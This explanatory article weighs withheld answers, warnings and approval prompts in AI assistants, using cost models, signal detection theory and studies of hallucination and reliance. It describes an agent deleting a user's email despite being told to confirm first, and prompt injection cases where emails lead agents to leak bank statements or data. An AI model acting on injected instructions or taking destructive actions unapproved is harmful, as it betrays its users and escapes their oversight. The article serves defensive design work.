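# Security and usability in AI interfaces: withheld answers, warnings and required checks

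## What are these measures meant to prevent, and what can they cost?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent text whether or not it is true. People use them to answer questions and, in decision-support tools, to recommend a diagnosis or a purchase that a person then accepts or rejects. Companies have also connected them to mailboxes, files and payment systems, which turns a model into an AI agent, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. Designers have three main ways to limit the harm from wrong answers and unwanted actions in the interface: withhold the output, attach a warning to it, or require the user to check it before anything happens.

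Withheld answers, warnings and required checks all burden users, who may lose a helpful answer, half a minute, some patience, or confidence in correct output. Security engineers have written about the tension between protection and ease of use for at least fifty years. AI products complicate it because the same notice or prompt may have to guard against an attacker, a mistake, and an agent that does more than its user wanted.

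### The measures in one email

Suppose an office manager has connected an AI assistant to a work mailbox. A supplier emails to ask whether the delivery date in their contract still stands and to request a copy of the signed contract. The manager tells the assistant to deal with it. The assistant reads the thread, drafts a reply that gives the date as March 14, and offers to attach the contract.

Withholding leaves a gap in that draft. If no message in the mailbox settles the date, the assistant can write the reply without a date and tell the manager why. This is called abstention, which means the AI gives no answer on a case and says so, usually because it is too uncertain. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Products also withhold when a filter flags material as dangerous. According to Google, if a user asks Gemini in Gmail to summarize several messages and one has malicious content,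 Gemini may not respond at all, or may use only the other messages. Google's notice for a request that fails entirely is "A security risk was identified and blocked", and its notice for a partial answer is "Some content was excluded for security reasons". If the message was harmless, this is a false alarm, a term for any warning, block or refusal applied to something harmless or correct.

A warning adds a notice but leaves the draft unchanged. A general warning is a fixed line under every draft, such as "The AI may be wrong." A targeted warning appears only on answers, or parts of answers, that the product flags as likely to be wrong. In this draft, it might be a colored mark on "March 14" and a note that two messages in the thread give different dates.

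The required check comes when the reply is ready to send. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the writer clicked "Details" to read the exact email ChatGPT had prepared, then clicked "Allow", and the email arrived seconds later. A request like this for permission to take one action is called an approval prompt. It is one form of verification friction, which is any step that makes a person wait, think, check or confirm before using an output or letting an action run.

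Vendors let customers loosen these checks. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, but owners of team and enterprise plans decide whether members can allow these actions without a prompt each time. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that start at "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before reading app information. With "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. With "Allow low-risk actions", it approves low-risk steps automatically but may ask for confirmation of riskier ones or refuse them.

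### Error, attack and overreach

Suppose the contract actually gives the date as May 14. The model has then produced a plausible but wrong date without anyone tampering with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to such errors, defines hallucinated information as plausible output that is unfaithful to the source, policy or evidence it should reflect. It discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

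In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an AI reads, aiming to make it act against its user. The attacker can do this by sending an email, without having access to the mailbox. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight email, where one message misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at the firm Aim Security found a similar vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could have leaked sensitive data without any action by the user before Microsoft patched it.

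The underlying weakness is harder to patch. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can fix that flaw because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model processes the manager's request and the supplier's email alike as text from which to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should instead reduce its likelihood and impact, above all with ordinary software that limits what the model can do. David C also passes on a rule that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly to the office manager's mailbox,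 the rule would be safe but would remove the feature the manager wanted, because the assistant would lose its ability to send files as soon as it opened the supplier's message.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that, according to Google, attackers increasingly use methods that adapt to get past the defenses they meet. Honest errors do not adapt when a developer adds a filter, so a detection rate that holds for errors may not hold for attacks. Google's defenses for Gemini include requiring users to confirm risky actions.

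An agent can also do damage without an attacker or a false statement. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She had first tried the assistant on a small test list, but her full inbox was too large for the instructions she had relied on there. Ahmed mentions "compaction", in which earlier text is condensed when a session grows too long for the model to take in at once. Instructions can be lost in the process. Yue's check was an instruction to the model, so it depended on what the model retained, unlike software that blocks every deletion until someone presses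 a button.

The measures look different against each danger, as the office manager's email shows:

| Danger | What goes wrong | Withholding | Warning | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The draft gives the wrong delivery date | The assistant leaves the date blank and explains why | A mark appears beside the date | The manager has to open the contract clause before sending |
| Hostile content | A hidden line in the thread asks for bank statements | The product leaves that message out and reports the exclusion | A notice flags suspicious instructions in the thread | The prompt lists the recipient and every attachment |
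| Damaging action | The agent starts sending the contract to everyone in the thread | The product has no function for bulk sending | A notice points out that some recipients are outside the firm | Nothing leaves until the manager clicks "Allow" |

Specialists disagree about how much weight each danger deserves. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a ranking of the security risks of language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the August 2026 edition, in which practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running. "Excessive agency", OWASP's name for damaging actions that follow from too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth place to third, and misinformation from ninth to seventh. A ranking by recorded incidents would put misinformation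 near the top and leave prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the record would be just as thin if practitioners overrated the danger, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen significant use of the technique by attackers. The case for guarding against injection rests more on how the models work, and on what an agent with access to a mailbox could disclose, than on recorded losses.

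### The price in usability

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, confirmed in 2023) gives the standard definition of usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can reach their goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach those goals. Researchers usually measure it as task success, which here would be the share of replies sent with the right date and the right file. Efficiency is the resources people use relative to what they achieve. The common measure is time, such as the seconds between the manager's request and the sent reply, but effort and money also count. Satisfaction is how far people's responses to using the product meet their needs and expectations, and researchers generally measure it by asking for ratings.

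Under this definition, a protective measure can improve usability in some ways while reducing it in others. An approval prompt that catches a wrong attachment lowers efficiency but raises effectiveness. ISO also lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome of use, including harm to people other than the user, such as a client whose details appear in the contract. A study that records only time and ratings will capture the prompt's drawbacks but miss most of its benefits. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how often errors occur and how serious each one is.

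People can give higher ratings to an interface that leads them to worse decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose a car using either a language-model search tool or conventional search. Participants found the language-model tool more satisfying even when their decisions with it were less accurate. In another study they review, explanations attached to AI answers raised people's opinion of the answers but also made them more likely to rely on incorrect ones. A product team that designed its interface only to raise satisfaction scores could remove the friction that helps users catch mistakes.

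Besides taking time, prompts hand a security decision to someone who may be badly placed to make it. OpenAI advises users to check carefully that an action looks right and that any information in it is appropriate to share. The office manager can do that for a contract and a familiar address, but it is harder to judge whether an agent should open an unfamiliar link while logged in to a bank. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about an OpenAI agent that can act inside a user's logged-in accounts, says that leaving such decisions to users puts an unfair burden on almost all of them.

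In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The last, "psychological acceptability", requires the interface to be easy to use, so that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The interface should also match the user's own idea of what needs protecting, because people make errors when they have to translate that idea into very different terms. With the permission settings described above, a manager who wants nobody outside the firm to see the price list has to choose between "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions", and neither option refers to price lists or outsiders. Two of the other principles reduce the burden on the user. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless there is a reason to permit it, and least privilege gives a program only the access its job requires. Saltzer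 and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings of likely trouble, not as absolute rules.

Most warnings and checks are meant to prevent over-reliance, which is following output that is wrong, as when the manager sends the supplier the incorrect date "March 14". The opposite error is under-reliance, which is rejecting correct output that would have helped. The manager would make this error by throwing away a draft with the right date and spending ten minutes writing another. Warnings and checks can cause unwarranted skepticism, in which people reject more correct output without getting better at telling right from wrong. They can also lead to habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that repeats without consequence. A manager who has approved two hundred harmless emails may well approve the next without looking at the address.

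### Doubting, checking and relying

People who over-rely on an AI may still doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. Reliance is whether the response affects what the person decides.

Any of these can occur without the others. The manager may suspect the date is wrong but send it anyway because the supplier is waiting and the contract is forty pages long. Or the manager may delete it on a hunch without opening the contract, which prevents an error if the date was wrong and is under-reliance if it was right. A check can also fail, as when the manager reads the clause for an earlier shipment and is reassured about a wrong date. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want researchers to record attempted and successful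 verification separately.

Doubt can come from the response itself, for instance when the date clashes with what the manager remembers, or from knowing that certain types of content, such as figures, policy terms or citations, tend to contain errors. Wrong answers are often as fluent and confident as right ones, so a person who waits for something in the text to look odd may miss the error.

The distinction also affects how much an experiment can prove. A warning is meant to raise skepticism, and a link to the relevant clause makes verification easier, but researchers mostly measure the reliance that results. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, while six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. If participants follow less AI advice after a warning, that result alone doesn't show whether they caught more errors or just accepted less advice, good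 or bad.

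## When is a check or a withheld answer worth its cost?

An office manager who opens the contract to check a date spends the same two minutes whether the AI's draft was right or wrong, but those minutes pay off only if it was wrong. Five quantities are enough for a first calculation of whether a targeted warning is worth that time:

- p, the share of answers that are wrong
- L, the loss from each error that nobody catches
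- c, the cost of checking one answer and correcting it if necessary
- h, the share of wrong answers that the product flags
- f, the share of right answers that the product flags, which are its false alarms

### The price of a flag

Assume at first that the user checks every flagged answer and no others, and that every check succeeds. Without flags, the average loss per answer is pL. With flags, the user pays c for each flagged answer, right or wrong, and still loses L on each error that the product failed to flag. The average cost per answer is then:

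c[ph + (1 − p)f] + p(1 − h)L

Flagging pays when this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − h)L from both sides leaves c[ph + (1 − p)f] < phL, and solving for p gives:

p > fc / (h(L − c) + fc)

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and the product flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Checking an answer takes 2 minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 60. The product flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. Checking these 135 answers takes 270 minutes, and the ten unflagged errors waste another 600, for a total of 870 minutes. The total would be 3,000 minutes with no checks and 2,000 if every answer were checked. The flags are therefore well worth having, even though about 70% of them are false alarms.

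The result changes with the quality of the model. This table repeats the calculation for other error rates, with costs in minutes per 1,000 answers:

| Answers that are wrong | Flags | Flags that mark an error | Cost with flags | Cost with no checks | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 2,880 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 870 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 334 | 600 | 2,000 |
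| 0.2% | 101 | 1.6 | 227 | 120 | 2,000 |

The flags break even when about 0.43% of answers are wrong. Below that rate, users spend more time on false alarms than the flags save them, so switching to a more accurate model can make the same warning a net loss of time. If 0.2% of answers were wrong, the product would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of right answers to under about 4.6% for the flags to save time overall. Once more than about 13% of answers are wrong, the errors that the flags miss waste so much time that checking every answer is faster overall.

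A product can flag answers selectively only if it has some sign of which ones may be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six document tasks typical of financial firms and estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the tool stated no confidence in its answers, the reviewer had to inspect all of them. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 model-task combinations. Adding a second pass, in which the model reread its own output, cut the share to 44%, but the tool took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and met the limit in 16 of 20 combinations.

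Stated confidence was much less useful on some tasks than on others. When the tools summarized real company filings, it was almost useless for separating right claims from wrong ones (it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Ahuja used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, for four of the six tasks, so firms may have to review more than these results suggest.

### When people skip or shorten the check

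Now suppose that instead of checking every flag, users check only one in seven, chosen without regard to whether it marks an error, and spend five seconds dismissing each of the others. They check about 19 answers in 39 minutes, dismiss 116 flags in 10 minutes, and catch fewer than six of the 50 errors. The remaining errors add 2,657 minutes, for a total of about 2,705. The detector is as good as before, but most of its benefit is lost. If users dismissed every flag, the total would be 3,011 minutes, slightly worse than having no flags.

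People can also miss errors when they check, and researchers have measured how often this happens with dangerous agent actions. If users checked all 135 flagged answers but caught only half of the errors among them, the total would be 2,070 minutes, which is more than if they checked every answer and caught every error.

How long a person should spend checking an answer depends partly on how often the model is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises with the time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the paper's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes 10, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%),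 or about 12 minutes for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and less than one minute for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

In both cases 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, because the person checks less as the model improves. A better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts sent with errors until its own error rate falls below break-even. Making errors faster to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces the number that go out. The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and in Lijo's simulations the share of missed errors drifts under other patterns.

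A more robust finding is that people who underestimate the error rate check less and let more errors through. In the same example, with a true error rate above about 8.5%, someone who believes the rate is a tenth of what it is saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 overall, once the extra errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. If the error rate is uncertain, checking too much therefore loses less time than checking too little.

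Lijo tested how false confidence affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had to check nine figures in a business brief drafted by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. In 40 paired trials, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of giving the true rate, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. By the instructions' measure, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but more products now use one AI to review another's work.

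A check may also take much longer than two minutes. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. When a check takes that long, reviewing every output is justified only if errors are frequent or would cause a very large loss.

### Chow's rule for withholding

Withholding an answer has a price too, since a manager whose draft arrives without a date has to find the date. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), written about pattern-recognition systems, gives the best rule for trading errors against withheld answers. In terms of costs, a system should withhold an answer when the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss if it is wrong, exceeds the cost of giving no answer. If w is that cost, the rule is to withhold when:

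P(error) × L > w

If finding the date takes the manager 10 minutes and a wrong date would lose them 60, the assistant should leave the date out whenever the chance of error is above one in six. If the supplier is waiting and a missing date would lose 30 minutes, the assistant should give the date unless it is more likely to be wrong than right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for withholding an answer vary from case to case, so one assistant can apply different thresholds to different questions. The chance of error also varies between answers. An assistant with an overall error rate of 5% may be almost certain of one date but unable to decide between two possibilities for another.

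*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. One is ambiguity, as when two messages in the thread give different dates and nothing settles which is right. The other is novelty, as when the contract is unlike anything in the model's training data. Chow's rule is harder to apply to novel cases because it needs a good estimate of the probability of error, and the model's estimate may be badly wrong on unfamiliar material.

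*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates are wrong. If the assistant puts the chance of a wrong date at 10% when it is really 30%, it will give the date at an expected loss of 18 minutes, although leaving it out would lose only 10. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images.

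In the flagging example, users lose less time if the product withholds suspect answers than if it flags them, whenever they would check fewer than about half of the flags. If the product withheld all 135 suspect answers and users lost 10 minutes on each, the total would be 1,950 minutes, including the time lost to the ten errors it failed to spot. With flags, the total would be 870 minutes if users checked every one, but 2,705 minutes if they ignored six in seven.

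### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right output from wrong and their general readiness to reject output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and F the share of right outputs that the person rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity and criterion are then:

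d′ = z(H) − z(F)

k = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Researchers usually write the criterion as c, but k avoids confusion with the cost of checking. A person with zero sensitivity rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. A person with a high criterion rarely rejects an output, and one with a negative criterion rejects readily. The detector in the flagging example, with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, has a sensitivity of about 2.1 and a criterion of about 0.2.

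Suppose the office manager rejects 50% of wrong drafts, then 74% after the product adds a warning. A detection rate alone cannot show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* for tasks that require sustained attention. If the manager rejects 10% of right drafts both before and after, sensitivity has risen from 1.28 to 1.92, and the warning has improved the manager's judgment. If rejections of right drafts have risen from 10% to 26%, sensitivity is still 1.28 and only the criterion has moved, from 0.64 to 0, so the manager's added skepticism is unwarranted.

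Even so, a lower criterion can be worthwhile when errors are common. Suppose replacing a rejected draft takes 10 minutes and sending a wrong one loses 60. If 5% of drafts are wrong, lowering the criterion from 0.64 to 0 raises the total time lost per 1,000 drafts from 2,700 minutes to about 3,630. If 20% are wrong, it reduces the total from 7,800 minutes to about 6,700.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general formula for the best threshold. Here, a draft is rejected when the evidence is more than that many times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a right one. The threshold is the ratio of right to wrong drafts, multiplied by the loss from rejecting a right draft and divided by the gain from rejecting a wrong one. It is 19 × 10/50 = 3.8 when 5% of drafts are wrong, and 4 × 10/50 = 0.8 when 20% are wrong.

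Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) explain in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that the best criterion also depends on how much right and wrong outputs resemble each other. For a given level of sensitivity, a person can miss fewer errors only by raising more false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of people taking AI advice, that accepting more of it helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

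Benk and Miller's experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) shows what an accuracy score can miss. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation. A hit in this study is detecting a theme that is present, so the criterion measures reluctance to report a theme, not reluctance to reject an AI's output.

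With recommendations, people needed less evidence to report a theme; their criterion fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Benk and Miller found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those without AI help, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their criterion was no different.

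Small numbers make both measures unreliable. If a test contains four errors and a participant catches them all, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, so H becomes 4.5/5, or 0.9. With so few errors, the correction can affect the result about as much as the participant's skill, so it is better to estimate sensitivity over several tests.

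### Is it rational to ignore warnings?

People who dismiss warnings may have good reason. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that ignoring security advice is often rational, because the advice requires effort from every user but helps only the few who would otherwise become victims. By Herley's test, advice is worth following only if the reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, outweighs the effort.

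Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage, users lost an average of 2.22 minutes a year. Even if studying web addresses for one minute a day prevented every attack, it would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as the time it saved.

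Browser warnings about security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, did even worse. Herley knew of no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. Almost all of them came from legitimate sites with faulty or expired certificates, so p in the flagging formula was close to zero. But Herley also noted that attackers avoided using certificates so that they wouldn't trigger the warning. Counting the users saved misses any attacks that the warning deterred, so the benefit of a security check is harder to measure than that of catching honest errors.

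Users also have limited effort to give. One US government list that Herley cites had 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text, and a user who is already doing all they can has to drop some advice to follow any more. Similarly, one drawback of adding another approval prompt to an AI product is that it takes attention from the prompts already there.

The argument is weaker when losses are rare and very large. Herley objects to motivating users with worst cases, and the average loss is a fair guide for a bank customer who will get a refund. But an AI agent with access to payments or client files can do irreversible harm. Suppose one action in 10,000 causes a loss of 2,000 working hours. The expected loss is 12 minutes per action, so a reliable two-minute check saves, on average, six times as much time as it takes. Yet about 90% of users who skipped 1,000 of these checks would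 see nothing go wrong, and most would reasonably conclude that the checks were pointless.

Showing that such a check is unnecessary would also take a great deal of evidence. In this example, the check is worthwhile unless harm is rarer than one action in 60,000. By a rule that Lijo uses, showing with 95% confidence that harm is that rare would take about 180,000 actions in a row without harm. Comparing average losses also ignores the difference between one ruinous loss and many small ones with the same total. Lynn and colleagues expect risk-averse people to adjust their criterion to avoid the choice with more variable losses, which makes sense for a small firm that could not survive the worst outcome.

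Herley's argument is also incomplete when someone other than the user bears the loss. Banks covered almost all of their customers' losses from online fraud, so customers could ignore the advice at little personal risk. The phishing result doesn't depend on this, since even the full estimated US loss of $60 million a year came to only 33 cents per user. But whether anyone checks AI output can depend on who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) therefore models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to verify AI output, and gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs.

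In the flagging example, about 30% of the flagged answers were wrong, so each check saved almost 18 minutes on average across everyone affected. If 55 of the 60 minutes lost to each error fall on the supplier or a colleague, a two-minute check saves the manager only about 1.5 minutes on average. Dismissing the flag is then rational for the manager, even though it wastes time overall. If the check took one minute instead of two, it would save the manager time as well.

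## What happens when an AI withholds an uncertain answer?

Chow's rule depends on an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong, and it doesn't cover what people do when a system withholds an answer. An office manager whose draft arrives without a delivery date may look the date up, guess, or assume that nobody agreed on one. Chatbots also refuse requests that look like misuse, but that is a separate problem.

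### Confidence, thresholds and coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways developers can build abstention. In selective answering, the model writes an answer, separate software scores how likely the answer is to be right, and the product withholds it if the score is below a threshold. In abstention training, developers train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong.

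There are several ways to compute the confidence score. The simplest is to use the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Another is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning, so an assistant that gives "March 14" five times out of five scores as more confident than one that gives three different dates. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct.

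The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for these scores. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). The models also tended to guess when a question left out something essential, as when a supplier with two open orders asks about "the delivery date". They were wrong on 52.0% of the incomplete questions they attempted, and they stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts.

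Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is a useful guide to correctness, also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. The two numbers need to be read together. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per 100 questions, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05 against 8) but also far fewer right ones (about 5 against 72). The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions with the highest scores, so a fair comparison requires equal coverage.

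With coverage fixed, the error rate depends on how many errors the model makes and how many of them the system withholds:

error rate = (wrong answers produced − wrong answers withheld) / answers given

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the product withholds 300 answers. If it chooses those 300 at random, 40% of the remaining answers are wrong, the same as before. If 59% of the withheld answers are wrong, the error rate among the remaining answers falls to about 32%, and if 85% are wrong, it falls to about 21%.

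Zhang and colleagues found averages close to those two percentages across three models and three sets of factual questions, with 59% for word probabilities and 85% for semantic entropy. TruthRL, a leading form of abstention training, reached 84%. It still had a lower error rate than selective answering, but only because the training had also improved the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models purely for accuracy and applied a threshold afterwards, using a probe for the confidence score. At matched coverage, the error rate was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 percentage points lower, which is a small gain. The larger practical advantage is that developers can move the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Developers need that control for an assistant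 that handles both casual questions and contract dates. However, the tests used factual questions with known answers, and Ahuja found with company filings that scoring confidence in a long summary is harder.

### Why language models guess

Without a mechanism for withholding uncertain answers, language models tend to answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this tendency to two stages of training.

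In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that the share of errors a model generates is at least about twice the share of statements it would missort. A model must sort badly when facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from people's names. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors but match the text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly notes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

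Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, but may have given more to an answer rated fair despite some false statements.

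Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when the probability p of being right is greater than the target t. The penalty for an error is one point at a target of 50% and nine points at a target of 90%. TruthRL's rewards, which are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, amount to a target of 50%. That would be too low for the office manager's delivery date. By Chow's rule, the assistant should give the date only when it is at least five-sixths sure, which corresponds to a penalty of five points.

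*Nature* published a version of this work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and some test-makers now penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs a test of factual recall that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize abstention. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 is the top model on the current, harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer about 9%. So when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

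Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest score on that last measure, at 4%. But a model that never answered would score 0%, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that the firm's overall ranking now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that products can withhold uncertain answers without waiting for every benchmark to change. Their accuracy training gave no credit for abstaining, but a threshold outside the model could still withhold weak answers. However, accuracy training often weakened the model's signals of confidence, so the researchers had to refit the probe to the newly trained model so it could still identify errors.

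### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

Most estimates of how much it helps to withhold uncertain answers come from simulations. Researchers collect people's unaided decisions and the AI's predictions separately, then use the unaided decision wherever the AI would have withheld its answer. This assumes that a person who sees "no answer" decides the same way they would without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. It has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination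 of the three or none, so the clinicians made three separate treatment decisions for each case.

The clinicians handled their first three cases without AI. For the other six, a tool scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the tool had rated the condition as likely, and that they should judge for themselves.

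The main results cover 28 of the tool's 135 predictions, on which it was right only about 10% of the time. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

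Jabbour and colleagues compared two versions of an AI tool with no AI. Accuracy fell by 12 points when the tool showed wrong predictions and by seven points when it withheld them. The seven-point drop was not statistically significant. They did not compare the two versions with each other, so they report no significance test for the five-point difference.

Withholding removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" missed needed treatments about as often as those who saw a wrong prediction that the condition was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues note that for this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

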